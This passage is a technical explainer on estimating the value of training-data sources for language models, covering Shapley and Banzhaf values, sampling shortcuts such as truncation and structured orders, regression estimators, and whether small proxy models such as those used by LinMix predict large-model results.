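Leave-one-out is the right score when the developer is deciding about one source and is sure to keep the others, as with the lapsing licence for N1. If the developer might lose several sources together, as when all news publishers opt out, neither leave-one-out scores nor Shapley values predict the loss. Removing both archives causes a loss of 10, but their leave-one-out scores add up to 0 and their Shapley values to 7.33.

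Neither score is a safe guide to which combination of sources to buy. The Shapley value is suited to dividing a fixed sum among sources that are all in the model. The parties have to accept that every member of a group gets an equal share of the group's dividend, including any loss from overlap. A code owner might object that news publishers are easier to replace and should get less than half of the 4 that news and code create together.

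Sometimes the developer has to value a source before knowing which others it will get. Suppose each of the other sources has the same independent chance p of ending up in the training set. N1 adds nothing if N2 is present. Otherwise it adds 6 without C and 10 with C, so its expected contribution is (1 − p)(6 + 4p). C adds 2 if both archives are absent and 6 otherwise, so its expected contribution is 6 − 4(1 − p)².

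| Chance that each other source is included | N1 adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 |
| 50% (the Banzhaf value) | 4 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 5.96 |
| 100% (leave-one-out) | 0 | 6 |
| Average over all chances from 0% to 100% (the Shapley value) | 3.67 | 4.67 |

A developer that expects to license almost everything should therefore value each source at close to its leave-one-out score. A developer that has no idea how many owners will sign has a reason to use the Shapley value, even if it doesn't care about fairness.

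## Sampling when there are thousands of sources

A developer that estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions can use smaller models so that each training run takes less compute, but still has to decide how many runs to do and which coalitions to train on. The available methods differ in how much information they get from each run and in the assumptions they require about the utility.

### Averaging over random orders

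The simplest method, permutation sampling, follows the definition of the Shapley value. The developer puts all n sources in a random order, adds them one at a time, trains a model after each addition, and records how much each source changes v. It repeats this for m orders and averages the results. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would equal the Shapley value on average over many repetitions. The estimates also add up to v(D) − v(∅), because the changes along each order add up to that amount.

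The standard error of a source's estimate is s/√m, where m is the number of random orders sampled and s is the standard deviation of what the source adds across orders. In the running example, s is 3.9 for N1 and 1.9 for the code corpus. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the score would take about 113 random orders for N1 and 16 for the code corpus. The example has only six possible orders, so it doesn't need sampling, but in larger games too, a source with close substitutes takes more orders to score because it adds a lot in some orders and nothing in others.

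Jia and colleagues give a number of orders that guarantees a chosen accuracy for any utility with a known range:

m = (2r²n/ε²) × log(2n/δ)

Here r is the range of the utility, ε is the total error (the square root of the summed squared errors of all the scores), and δ is the chance that the error exceeds ε. Suppose there are 1,000 sources, the utility ranges from 0 to 1, and the developer wants a typical error of a tenth of the average score, with 95% confidence. The formula gives 2.1 billion orders, or about 2.1 trillion training runs. Most games need far fewer, because the formula has to hold for every utility, including those that a single source can change from zero to the maximum.

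Jia and colleagues note that some models can be trained on new data without starting again, so one pass through the data is enough to score every source in one ordering. With a language model, this shortcut would make a source's score depend on when it appeared in training, which the Shapley value is not meant to measure.

### Stopping an order early

Ghorbani and Zou introduced truncation in 2019 to shorten each order. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) explains that data added late in an order tends to change the model less. The developer therefore stops adding sources once the utility is close to that of the full set, and gives the remaining sources zero credit in that order.

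Stopping early saves training runs but treats some sources unfairly. If the running example also includes a medical site, M, that adds 1 to every coalition, the full set is worth 13, M's Shapley value is 1, and the other scores stay the same. If the developer stops each order at 90% of the full utility, or 11.7, it stops as soon as the code corpus and one archive have arrived, because together they are worth 12. This doesn't affect the other archive's score, because that archive would have added nothing. But M arrives after that point in 10 of the 24 possible orders, and gets 0 instead of 1 in each of them. Even if the developer samples many more orders, M's estimate settles at 0.58 instead of 1.

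The loss is worse for a source that adds value only late in an ordering. If M added 1 only to coalitions that already had both news and code, its Shapley value would be 0.42 and its truncated score would be 0. Truncation also gives 0 instead of a negative number to a source that makes a nearly complete corpus worse.

Seed noise adds another bias. A lucky training run can push the utility over the threshold and stop the pass through that ordering. The last source added then keeps credit that the next run would normally have cancelled.

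### Sampling each coalition size separately

Every coalition size counts equally towards a source's Shapley value, but random orders cover some sizes more often than others by chance. Stratified sampling removes this variation by drawing a fixed number of coalitions at each size, averaging within each size, and then averaging across sizes. This estimate is also unbiased.

In the original example with three sources, one draw at each size gives the code corpus its exact score of 4.67, because the corpus adds the same amount to either archive. Three random orders would give a standard error of 1.1. Drawing once at each size reduces the error less for N1, because N1 adds nothing to N2 but 10 to the code corpus. Its score is then either 2 or 5.33, with a standard deviation of 1.67, compared with 2.25 for three random orders.

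The drawback is that the developer draws separate coalitions for every source. Even one draw at each coalition size takes two training runs, one with the source and one without, so scoring all n sources takes about 2n² runs, or 2 million for 1,000 sources.

### A Latin square for four sources

Structured sampling balances the positions while still using whole orders, so that most training runs serve two sources: the one that has just arrived and the one that comes next. Andrés Azcoitia and colleagues plan the orders with a Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and once in each column. For the two archives, the code corpus and the medical site, the steps are:

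1. Write down a Latin square with four rows, such as 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123.
2. Shuffle the sources and assign them to the numbers. Suppose the shuffle makes C number 1, N2 number 2, M number 3 and N1 number 4.
3. Read each row as an order of arrival, and train a model after each arrival.
4. Average what each source added over the four orders. This completes one round.
5. For another round, keep the square but shuffle the sources again.

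| Row | Order of arrival | C adds | N2 adds | M adds | N1 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | C, N2, M, N1 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2341 | N2, M, N1, C | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3412 | M, N1, C, N2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 4123 | N1, C, N2, M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Average | | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | | 4.67 | 3.67 | 1 | 3.67 |

Every source appears once in every position, but the square does not balance which sources come before it. In this round, N1 is first whenever C is second. Repeating the round without a new shuffle would repeat the same error.

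Reshuffling makes the estimate unbiased. Every assignment of sources to numbers is equally likely, so each row on its own is a completely random order. The average amount a source adds in such an order is its Shapley value. The rows of one round depend on each other, but an average of unbiased numbers is unbiased whether or not they are independent. Here C scores 5 if an archive comes just before it in the cycle and 4 if M does. An archive is twice as likely, so C's average over all shuffles is 4.67.

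This argument fails for truncated orders, because sources that come after the cutoff get zero instead of their true contributions. This biases M's expected score in one direction, and running more rounds does not remove the bias.

### From 16 taxi companies to 4,968 drivers

Andrés Azcoitia and colleagues tested these methods on the 16 Chicago taxi companies, whose exact Shapley values they could calculate. They ran each method 50 times at each setting. Structured sampling had an average error of about 10% with on the order of n² training runs, and about 4% with on the order of n³. Random orders gave larger errors for the same amount of work. For 16 companies, one round takes 256 runs and 16 rounds take 4,096, while exact values take 65,535.

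The researchers warn that forecasts for the whole city may be a best case for structured sampling. Any company alone could forecast the city's demand almost perfectly, so whichever came first got nearly all the credit. Structured sampling suits this case because it puts every company first equally often. In a medium-sized district, where the companies' values differed much more, the errors were larger and structured sampling still did best, but by a smaller margin.

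In the same district, stopping at 95% of the full accuracy cut the running time 16-fold and doubled the percentage error. An order of 16 companies takes 16 training runs, so a 16-fold cut leaves about one run per order. This suggests that the first company usually reached the threshold alone. Structured sampling was also more sensitive to truncation than random orders, probably because it has less random error to begin with, so the bias from truncation makes up more of the total.

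The researchers then scored 4,968 individual drivers on their contribution to the city-wide forecast. They used eight rounds, or 39,744 orders, and again stopped at 95% accuracy. On average, seven randomly chosen drivers were enough to reach that threshold, which works out at roughly 280,000 training runs instead of 197 million.

Structured sampling probably helped here, because the first few drivers in an order got almost all the credit. It put each driver first exactly eight times. In the same number of random orders, each driver would have come first eight times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so some would have come first four times and others twelve.

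Nobody checked the drivers' scores against exact values, which are impossible to compute for so many players, so the 10% and 4% errors apply only to the 16 companies. If an order stops after about seven drivers, each driver's score depends on only about 56 contributions, and the rest count as zero. The number of rides a driver reported explained only 18% of the variation in the scores. The researchers take this as evidence that volume is a poor guide to value, but errors in the estimated scores would also weaken the relationship.

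The shortcut worked less well for smaller areas. In medium-sized and small districts, reaching the threshold took tens or hundreds of drivers. For their district-level results, the researchers scored small sets of drivers, such as sets of 20 in one busy district, instead of all of them at once.

A developer can also save runs by storing the utility of every coalition it has trained on. *Local Shapley* trains on each distinct coalition only once, but it is designed for models such as decision trees, in which only a few training examples affect any one prediction. With thousands of sources, a sampled coalition rarely comes up twice unless it is very small or contains nearly all the sources. For the taxi drivers, reusing the models trained on a single driver's data would have saved about 35,000 of the 280,000 runs.

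### Where truncation would stop for a language model

Seven drivers were enough because most drivers' rides follow the same daily pattern, but language models tend to keep improving slowly as they get more data. As an illustration, suppose a developer has 5,000 sources of equal size and usefulness, and the utility of any k of them is 1 − k^(−0.28). All 5,000 sources give a utility of 0.908, and seven give 0.42, less than half as much. Adding the sources one at a time would reach 95% of the full utility only after about 1,200 of them.

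| | Taxi drivers | Illustrative language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | 4,968 | 5,000 |
| Orders in eight rounds | 39,744 | 40,000 |
| Sources before an order stops | about 7 | about 1,200 |
| Training runs without truncation | 197 million | 200 million |
| Training runs with truncation | 280,000 | 48 million |
| Score lost by a source that adds the same to every coalition | 99.9% | 76% |

Truncation cuts the number of runs about 700-fold for the taxi drivers but only about fourfold in the illustration. If runs on smaller coalitions were proportionally shorter, the saving in computing power in the illustration would be about 17-fold, because truncation skips the longest runs. Even so, 48 million runs is far too many for a large language model.

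The last row of the table shows the loss of accuracy. When all sources are alike, truncation lowers every score by the same 5%, so their shares don't change. But an additional source that covers a rare language and adds the same small amount wherever it comes in the order would lose about three quarters of its score, because about three quarters of its positions come after the truncation point.

In this illustration, what a source adds depends only on its position, so a single untruncated round of 5,000 structured orders would give every score exactly. Random sampling would need about 29,000 orders to bring the standard error down to 10%. What a real source adds also depends on how much it overlaps with the sources before it, and balancing the positions doesn't reduce that part of the error.

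### How scores shrink as the number of sources grows

The finding by Tamine and colleagues that a source's Shapley value shrinks like log(n)/n also shows how small the sampling error has to be. The rate follows from how little a new source changes a large coalition. If a coalition already has k sources of average size, a new source of the same size makes up about 1/k of the data and can shift the overall mix by about that much. Averaging 1/k over all coalition sizes gives roughly log(n)/n. A source's value is then approximately:

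(its size ÷ the average size) × c × log(n)/n

where c measures how much the utility improves as the mix moves towards that source's data. For 5,000 sources, log(n)/n is about 0.0017. If c is 1 and the source is of average size, an error of 0.01 would be about six times its score.

The sampling error therefore has to shrink faster than log(n)/n. With m random orders, the error can be as large as the range of the utility divided by √m, so in the worst case the number of orders has to be far greater than n²/log²(n). For 5,000 sources, this threshold is about 345,000 orders, or 1.7 billion training runs without truncation. Tamine and colleagues prove that using far more orders than the threshold is enough, but some games may need fewer.

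The result assumes independent sources, a smooth utility, and an upper limit on source size. It also assumes that the utility depends only on the mix of data, not the amount, so doubling every source would change nothing. This is closer to a training run that is refilled to a fixed budget when sources are removed than to one that shrinks. Under this assumption, a source scores above zero only if it moves the mix in a more useful direction than the average source does. In the language-model illustration above, only the amount of data matters, and the average score shrinks even faster, in proportion to 1/n.

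The researchers tested the theory on artificial data with between 50 and 3,500 sources. Each source had up to 50 points with 30 coordinates each, and the utility was a smooth formula, so there were no models to train. As the number of sources grew, the estimates from random orders, stratified sampling and a method called DU-Shapley approached the predicted value. The random-order estimates converged faster than the worst-case theory suggests, because in this game a source adds little to most large coalitions and its contributions vary less.

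This test compared the estimates with the approximate formula, not with exact Shapley values. The theory also predicts that the relative error of stratified sampling and DU-Shapley shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/log(n), which only halves as the number of sources n grows from 50 to 3,500.

### One random pool for each coalition size

DU-Shapley replaces coalitions of whole sources with random pools of data. To score source i, the developer combines the other sources' documents. For each k from 0 to n − 1, the developer draws a random pool from them as large as k average sources, then trains one model on the pool and another on the pool plus source i. The score is the average of the n differences. This takes about 2n training runs per source, while an exact calculation requires 2^n coalitions. Scoring 5,000 sources would still take about 50 million runs.

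*DU-Shapley* (Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues, 2023) justifies the method for cases in which one or a few numbers describe how useful a coalition is. In the simplest case, all sources sample the same kind of data, so only the total number of examples matters. The paper also covers a regression method that sorts examples into bins, and linear regression with sources that have different amounts of noise in their data. In these cases, the estimate approaches the Shapley value as the number of sources grows. It was also more accurate than the sampling methods it was compared with.

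Random pools can misrepresent sources that are substitutes or complements. In the three-source example, N1 adds nothing to N2 and 10 to the code corpus, so it adds 5 on average. A random pool of the same size would be about half N2 and half code. If half of each is nearly as useful as the whole, the pool is already worth almost 12 and N1 adds almost nothing. N1's estimated Shapley value would then be about 2 instead of 3.67.

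Garrido-Lucero and colleagues also explain why they do not score each example separately and add up the scores for each source. Suppose one source has example A, a second has example B, a third has two copies of B, and a model works only if it is trained on both A and B. The second and third sources are interchangeable, and each has a Shapley value of 1/6, but adding up example scores would give the third source twice as much as the second.

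### Using each trained model for every source

In permutation sampling, a trained model contributes to the scores of at most two sources, unless the same coalition comes up again. Group testing, named after the practice of screening samples in batches, uses each model's utility to help score every source. Jia and colleagues draw random coalitions, favouring very small and very large ones, and train a model on each. They estimate the difference between two sources' Shapley values from the utilities of the coalitions that contain one source but not the other. They then find scores that agree with all these differences and add up to the utility of the full set of sources.

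The number of training runs needed for a guaranteed accuracy grows like n log²(n), compared with n² log(n) for permutation sampling. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) improved the method by adding an imaginary source that is worth nothing. The developer then needs to compare each source only with this one, which takes n comparisons instead of n(n − 1)/2. For the earlier example of 1,000 sources and 10% error, the paper's formula gives about 59 billion runs, instead of 2.1 trillion for permutation sampling.

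In practice, group testing has not been noticeably better than permutation sampling. Part of the reason is that a coalition containing both sources in a pair, or neither, gives no information about the difference between them. With 1,000 sources, only about 13% of sampled coalitions are informative about any given pair. Wang and Jia's main explanation is that permutation sampling measures marginal contributions directly. Two coalitions that differ by one source usually have similar utilities, so most of the shared utility cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Group testing compares unrelated coalitions, whose utilities can differ by much more than the value of any one source.

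Regression also uses every trained model for all the sources. The idea is to give each source a number, so that adding up the numbers of a coalition's members predicts its utility as closely as possible. If the numbers have to add up to the full utility, and each squared error has the weight

1 / [ (n choose |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

then the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. In the three-source example, these weights happen to be equal, and the best fit is 3.67 for each archive and 4.67 for the code corpus. The fit itself is poor. It predicts a utility of 8.33 for an archive with the code corpus, when the true figure is 12.

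The developer can fit the regression to a sample of coalitions. Kernel SHAP, a popular method, samples them in proportion to the weights above. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) instead samples them by leverage, the same measure of unusual inputs that Cook's distance uses. All coalitions of the same size have the same leverage, so the developer can pick a size between 1 and n − 1, with equal chances, and then pick a random coalition of that size.

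For a fixed level of accuracy, the number of evaluations needed provably grows only like n log(n), where n is the number of sources. For 5,000 sources, n log(n) is about 43,000, although the actual number of evaluations also depends on a constant and on the accuracy required. The estimated scores are guaranteed to predict the utilities almost as well as the true Shapley values do. When sources are strong substitutes or complements, even the true values predict the utilities poorly, so the guarantee allows larger errors in the scores.

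In experiments, the method had about half the error of an optimised version of Kernel SHAP. The advantage was largest when evaluations were few relative to the number of players and when the utilities were noisy, and both conditions would hold when scoring the sources of a large language model. But the players in these experiments were the input features of a trained model, such as the columns of a table. Evaluating a coalition of features takes one or more predictions, while evaluating a coalition of data sources takes a training run.

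### Pairing each order with its reverse

A developer can often reduce the error by also running each sampled order in reverse. If N1 comes first in one order, it comes last in the other, so a high contribution in one tends to be averaged with a low contribution in the other. In the three-source example, averaging an order with its reverse gives N1 a score of 3, 3 or 5, depending on the pair. The standard deviation is 0.94, compared with 2.76 for the average of two independent orders. For the code corpus, the standard deviation falls from 1.33 to 0.94.

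Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works. Let S be the sources that come before i in an order, and let T be the ones that come after. In the reversed order T comes first, so the two contributions of source i add up to:

[ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ] + [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ] = [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(T) ] − [ v(S) − v(T ∪ {i}) ]

Each bracket on the right compares a coalition with its complement, the set of all sources outside it, so any utility the two have in common cancels. Shapley values therefore depend only on how each coalition's utility differs from its complement's, which Fumagalli and colleagues call the odd part of the utility. The rest of the utility doesn't affect any source's score, but it adds random error to the estimates unless the developer samples each coalition together with its complement.

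OddSHAP samples coalitions together with their complements and fits decision trees to the utilities. It uses the trees to find the most important interactions among odd numbers of players, then runs a regression on only those interactions and the individual players. The Shapley values of the fitted formula are the estimates.

OddSHAP had the best average rank among 11 methods tested on eight games with between 14 and 101 players, using about 100 evaluations per player. In the game with 101 players, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for leverage-score sampling and 2.7 for permutation sampling. The players in these games were also input features, scored to explain a single prediction. Most of the games used models based on decision trees, which may favor OddSHAP because it starts by fitting trees.

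In a comparison by Fumagalli and colleagues with 10,000 evaluations, paired sampling was more accurate than unpaired sampling on every dataset. But pairing gives only half as many independent observations for the same number of evaluations, and they say that unpaired sampling can sometimes do better. At 100 evaluations per source, scoring 5,000 data sources would take 500,000 training runs.

### Grouping sources into a hierarchy

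The developer can also reduce the number of players by grouping the sources. The Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups, averages only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. Together, a group's members receive the Shapley value their group would have if every group were a single player. In the three-source example, the archives would split the 8 points of the merged news source equally.

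Sun and colleagues use a related method that treats each member of one group as a separate player and each of the other groups as a single player. With 5,000 sources in 71 groups of about 70, there are about 140 players at a time instead of 5,000. This number is lowest when there are about √n groups. Exact values for 140 players are still infeasible to compute, so the developer would have to sample. Eight rounds of structured sampling for each group would take about 11 million training runs, compared with 200 million without groups.

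The method uses the same coalitions as the Owen value but weights them differently, so the scores may not add up to the full utility. In the three-source example, each archive would get 3.67 and the code corpus 4, a total of 11.33 instead of 12. Sun and colleagues correct the total by adding the same amount to every score. They tested the method on image datasets, treating each image as a player and grouping the images by how similarly a trained model classified them.

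Scoring only the groups takes far fewer runs, about 40,000 for eight structured rounds with 71 groups. The parties can then agree on a simpler rule for dividing each group's score among its members. The scores still depend on how the groups are chosen, as they did when one publisher bought both news archives.

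## Small proxy models in place of the frontier model

A proxy model is a small model that a developer trains in place of the large one to estimate the effect of a choice of data. Proxies make it feasible to train on hundreds of thousands of coalitions. The scores describe the small model, so they help only if the sources would affect the large model in much the same way.

### What the runs would cost

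A training run takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. The proxies that Baniecki and colleagues trained for LinMix at 288 domains have about 60 million parameters and read 2 billion tokens, so each one takes:

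6 × (6 × 10⁷) × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ operations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so the largest runs of 2026 may use far more.

| Task | Proxy runs | Operations | Share of Grok 4's run |
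|---|---|---|---|
| LinMix with 288 domains | 1,024 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.0001% |
| Leave-one-out for 5,000 sources | 5,001 | 4 × 10²¹ | 0.0007% |
| Eight structured rounds, stopping after about 7 sources | 280,000 | 2 × 10²³ | 0.04% |
| Eight structured rounds, stopping after about 1,200 sources | 48 million | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7% |
| Eight structured rounds without truncation | 200 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 28% |

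The third row uses the approximate number of runs for the taxi drivers that Andrés Azcoitia and colleagues scored. The fourth row comes from the illustrative learning curve for a language model and is more realistic. A large developer could afford even 7% of the cost of a frontier run if the scores were worth having.

Training compute rises quickly with the size of the proxy. Developers usually give a larger model proportionally more text, so doubling the parameters quadruples the operations. Training a model of 1.4 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens takes about 400 times as many operations as training a LinMix proxy, and 48 million such runs would take 26 times as many as training Grok 4. A developer who wants to test millions of coalitions therefore has to use very small models, which are trained on very little text from each source. If 5,000 equal sources share 2 billion tokens, each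 supplies 400,000, about the length of three novels.

### How LinMix scores a domain

LinMix needs far fewer runs because it fits a simple formula to the results. The procedure is:

1. Cap each domain's share of the training mix. With 288 domains, the cap is 5.63 times the domain's natural share of the corpus.
2. Put the domains in a random order and fill each to its cap until the token budget runs out. The last domain to get any tokens may get only part of its cap, and the rest get none.
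3. For the next proxy, reverse the order, so that the domains left out of the first mix come first in the second.
4. Train a proxy on each mix and measure its utility.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts utility from the domains' shares. Each domain's coefficient, minus the average coefficient, is its score.
6. Build the large model's mix by filling domains to their caps, starting with the highest score.

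Suppose N1, N2 and the code corpus C are equally large, the cap limits each to half of a run, and a half-and-half mix has the same utility as the corresponding coalition. The order N1, C, N2 gives a mix of N1 and C, with a utility of 12. The reversed order gives a mix of N2 and C, also with a utility of 12. Another pair of runs includes the mix of the two archives, which has a utility of 6. The regression then gives each archive a coefficient of 6 and code a coefficient of 18. Subtracting the average leaves −4 for each archive and 8 for code. The final mix is half code and half one of the archives, which is the best mix the cap allows.

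Earlier methods sample their mixes from a Dirichlet distribution, which draws random shares around the corpus's natural proportions. With 288 domains, a draw far from those proportions nearly always exceeds a cap, so Baniecki and colleagues had to keep the Dirichlet mixes close to the natural proportions. The proxies' performance on HellaSwag then varied only a fifth as much as with LinMix's mixes, which gave the regression little variation to fit.

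The researchers trained 1,024 proxies with each kind of sampling and checked how well regressions fitted to them ranked held-out runs. With Dirichlet sampling, no regression had a rank correlation above 0.39. Fitting to half of the LinMix proxies worked better than fitting to all 1,024 Dirichlet proxies, and the linear regression did about as well as the best nonlinear one. With only 24 domains, both kinds of sampling worked well.

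### Results on larger models

Baniecki and colleagues then trained larger models on the mixes and compared the results with those of two earlier methods. RegMix fits decision trees to the proxies' results, and *Olmix* (2026) fits an exponential formula. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Benchmark | Natural mix | RegMix | Olmix | LinMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 24 domains | ARC (science questions) | 43.7 | 49.6 | 48.6 | 51.0 |
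| 1B, 24 domains | HellaSwag | 54.3 | 56.3 | 55.0 | 56.8 |
| 1B, 288 domains | ARC | 43.6 | 44.9 | 43.5 | 51.1 |
| 1B, 288 domains | HellaSwag | 54.1 | 54.7 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| 4B, 40 domains | HellaSwag | 63.2 | 65.9 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
| 4B, 40 domains | MBPP (programming) | 30.4 | 30.4 | 30.2 | 44.4 |
| 4B, 40 domains | GSM8K (mathematics) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 29.4 | 33.7 |

The four-billion-parameter models were each trained on 80 billion tokens, and their data mixes came from a separate set of 512 proxies with 100 million parameters each. The MBPP mix also scored highest on HumanEval, a programming test it was not built for, at 28.0% compared with 24.4% for Olmix.

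These mixes are good, but that is weak evidence that each domain's score is right. At 288 domains, a linear regression fitted to the Dirichlet proxies ranked unseen proxies badly, yet it picked a mix that reached 59.7% on HellaSwag and beat both older methods. Most of the gain over Olmix therefore came from the linear formula and from filling domains to their caps, and less than two points came from better sampling. A developer choosing a mix can tolerate errors in individual scores because they partly cancel when many domains are combined, but they don't cancel for a publisher whose pay depends on one domain's score.

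### What the linear fit hides

In the three-source example, the regression predicts all three sampled mixes perfectly, even though the archives are substitutes and code complements them. But for a run on code alone, which is outside the sampled mixes, it predicts a utility of 18 when the true figure is 2. The cap keeps the developer from acting on that prediction, but it also means that a close fit to capped mixes is weak evidence about small coalitions.

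A linear formula also ignores diminishing returns. In the 24-domain experiment, the plain version of LinMix drew on only four domains for HellaSwag (health, home and hobbies, food, and adult content), and the resulting model scored 54.3%, the same as with the natural mix. The 56.8% in the table came from a variant that gave each additional token from a domain less weight, which spread the mix over eight domains.

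Baniecki and colleagues work out how the scores relate to Shapley and Banzhaf values. If each piece of data added the same amount to every training set, all these methods would give the same scores, apart from a change of scale and a constant shared by all domains. Otherwise, LinMix's coefficients resemble a weighted Banzhaf value, in which every other source is present with the same fixed probability. That probability is about one divided by the cap factor, or 18% with 288 domains. At 18%, the formula used earlier for uncertain licensing gives each archive 5.5 and the code corpus 3.3, whereas code has the highest Shapley value. LinMix also keeps the size of the run constant, so its coefficients would differ somewhat, but the example shows that the cap can determine which source ranks first.

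The 288 domains form 41,328 pairs, far too many to estimate an interaction for each from 1,024 runs. The nonlinear regressions could have picked up some of the interactions but fitted no better. Either interactions made little difference to the ranking of these mixes, or there were too few runs to find them. A publisher with a low score therefore can't tell whether its text is of little use or duplicates someone else's.

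### Do small and large models agree?

RegMix's core assumption is that if one mix beats another on a small model, it will usually do so on a large one. A survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), calls this "rank invariance". The evidence for it is fairly good for whole mixes. Olmix compared proxies with one-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixes. Rankings from proxies of 15 million parameters or more had a correlation of about 0.89 with those from the larger models, compared with 0.73 for proxies of one million. In LinMix's own test, rankings predicted by a regression fitted to 30-million-parameter proxies had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the actual rankings of models with 60 and 100 million parameters.

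Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) covered a wider range in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia or arXiv papers and four produced by automatic selection methods. They then measured how well a small model's loss on a test predicted the loss of the 760-million-parameter model trained on the same data.

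A proxy with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less compute than the largest model, agreed with it at an R² of 0.99 on both C4 (a web corpus) and HellaSwag. The R² was 0.97 on TriviaQA, a trivia test, but only 0.65 on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. The smallest proxies, which used 370 times less compute, agreed poorly with the large model on both SQuAD and TriviaQA. On HellaSwag, some proxies did no better than guessing, yet their losses still tracked the large model's closely, so low accuracy does not explain the poor agreement.

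Shapley values depend on small differences between nearly identical coalitions, which this experiment did not test. Khaddaj and colleagues compared datasets as different as books and scientific papers. An R² of 0.99 leaves a typical prediction error of about a tenth of the spread between datasets, and one source among thousands would probably change the loss by much less than that. The errors for two similar coalitions may mostly cancel, in which case the proxy would still work, but results from ten very different datasets can't show whether they do.

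How well small models predict the best corpus also depends on the test. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, up to one billion parameters, on 25 corpora. It found that predicting the best corpus with small models took much less compute for the knowledge test MMLU and for ARC than for HellaSwag. For SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, the best corpus was hard to predict with models of any size.

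Scores also appear to depend on the particular model. In *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values*, Schoch, Mishra and Ji (2023) scored individual fine-tuning examples by training a linear classifier on a language model's internal representation of the text, then dropped the lowest-scoring examples. On a small test of logical inference, this raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model, from 78.8% to 80.1%. When the representations came from another model, DistilBERT, the same procedure lowered RoBERTa's accuracy to 76.2%.

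### The learning rate of the proxy

A small change in how proxies of the same size are trained can reverse their ranking of datasets. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 125 million parameters on the web corpus DCLM and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. The original corpus gave the better model at one commonly used learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate.

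They argue that training every proxy with the same settings, as is usual, is unfair to some datasets, because developers tune a large model's settings to its data. Their main experiment compared 23 datasets using proxies of about 70 to 125 million parameters and larger models tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between the proxies' and larger models' results was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at rates below 0.0001. They recommend rates between 0.000001 and 0.00001. LinMix's 60-million-parameter proxies used a peak rate of 0.0029, nearly 300 times the top of that range.

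A single training step shows why. The change in test loss has two parts. The first is proportional to the learning rate and measures how far the training data moves the model in the direction that lowers test loss. The second is proportional to the square of the learning rate and depends on the curvature of the loss. At very low learning rates, only the first part matters, and it tends to rank datasets the same way for small and large models.

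A tiny learning rate makes rankings of datasets more reliable, but it could hide the substitutes and complements that the Shapley value is supposed to account for. In a single step, the first part is the average of the sources' separate effects, weighted by their shares of the mix, so N2 would get as much credit alongside N1 as without it. Overlap appears only once the model has learned enough from N1 for N2 to add less, and a model with a tiny learning rate learns slowly. Wang, Wu and colleagues did not test this because they were choosing between whole datasets.

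### When the best data depends on size

A small model may learn nothing from a source that a large model would learn well. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. Models of 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At a share of 20%, recall stayed near zero even after the model had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times. With the mix held constant, recall jumped from near zero to more than 60% once the model passed a certain size.

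Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model lowers its average loss most by getting better at common web text, so it stores few of the rarer facts. A larger model has enough capacity to store more of them. The loss showed the same jump, so a smoother measure of utility would not solve the problem.

Suppose a developer scores 5,000 equal sources with proxies of this size and refills every run to the same length. A single archive would make up 30% or more of the text only in coalitions of three sources or fewer, which carry 0.06% of the Shapley weight. If the archive resembled the biographies, its facts would add almost nothing to its score, even if the frontier model later memorised them. The threshold depends on how often each fact appears, so an archive with fewer facts, repeated more often, would score higher.

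The balance between kinds of text can also shift more gradually. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, trained models of three sizes on a mix of mathematical and factual text. Going from the small model to the large one reduced the loss on factual text 4.3 times as much as going from the small model to the medium one, compared with only 2.4 times for mathematics. A larger share of the improvement on factual text therefore came between the medium and large models.

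They put this into a formula for the loss:

loss = C + the sum, over kinds of text i, of K(i) / [ s(i)^α(i) × M^β(i) ]

Here s(i) is the share of the mix that belongs to kind i and M is the size of the model. C, K(i), α(i) and β(i) are constants estimated from training runs. Because each kind of text has its own exponent β(i), the best mix can change with M. The researchers fitted the formula to models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million are active for any one token. They then used it to choose a mix for a model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active. The mix improved benchmark results by up to 3% over earlier methods and took half as much compute to find. A developer could extrapolate source scores in the same way, but would need proxies of several sizes. Li and colleagues got the smallest errors by concentrating their runs on the smallest and largest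 sizes.

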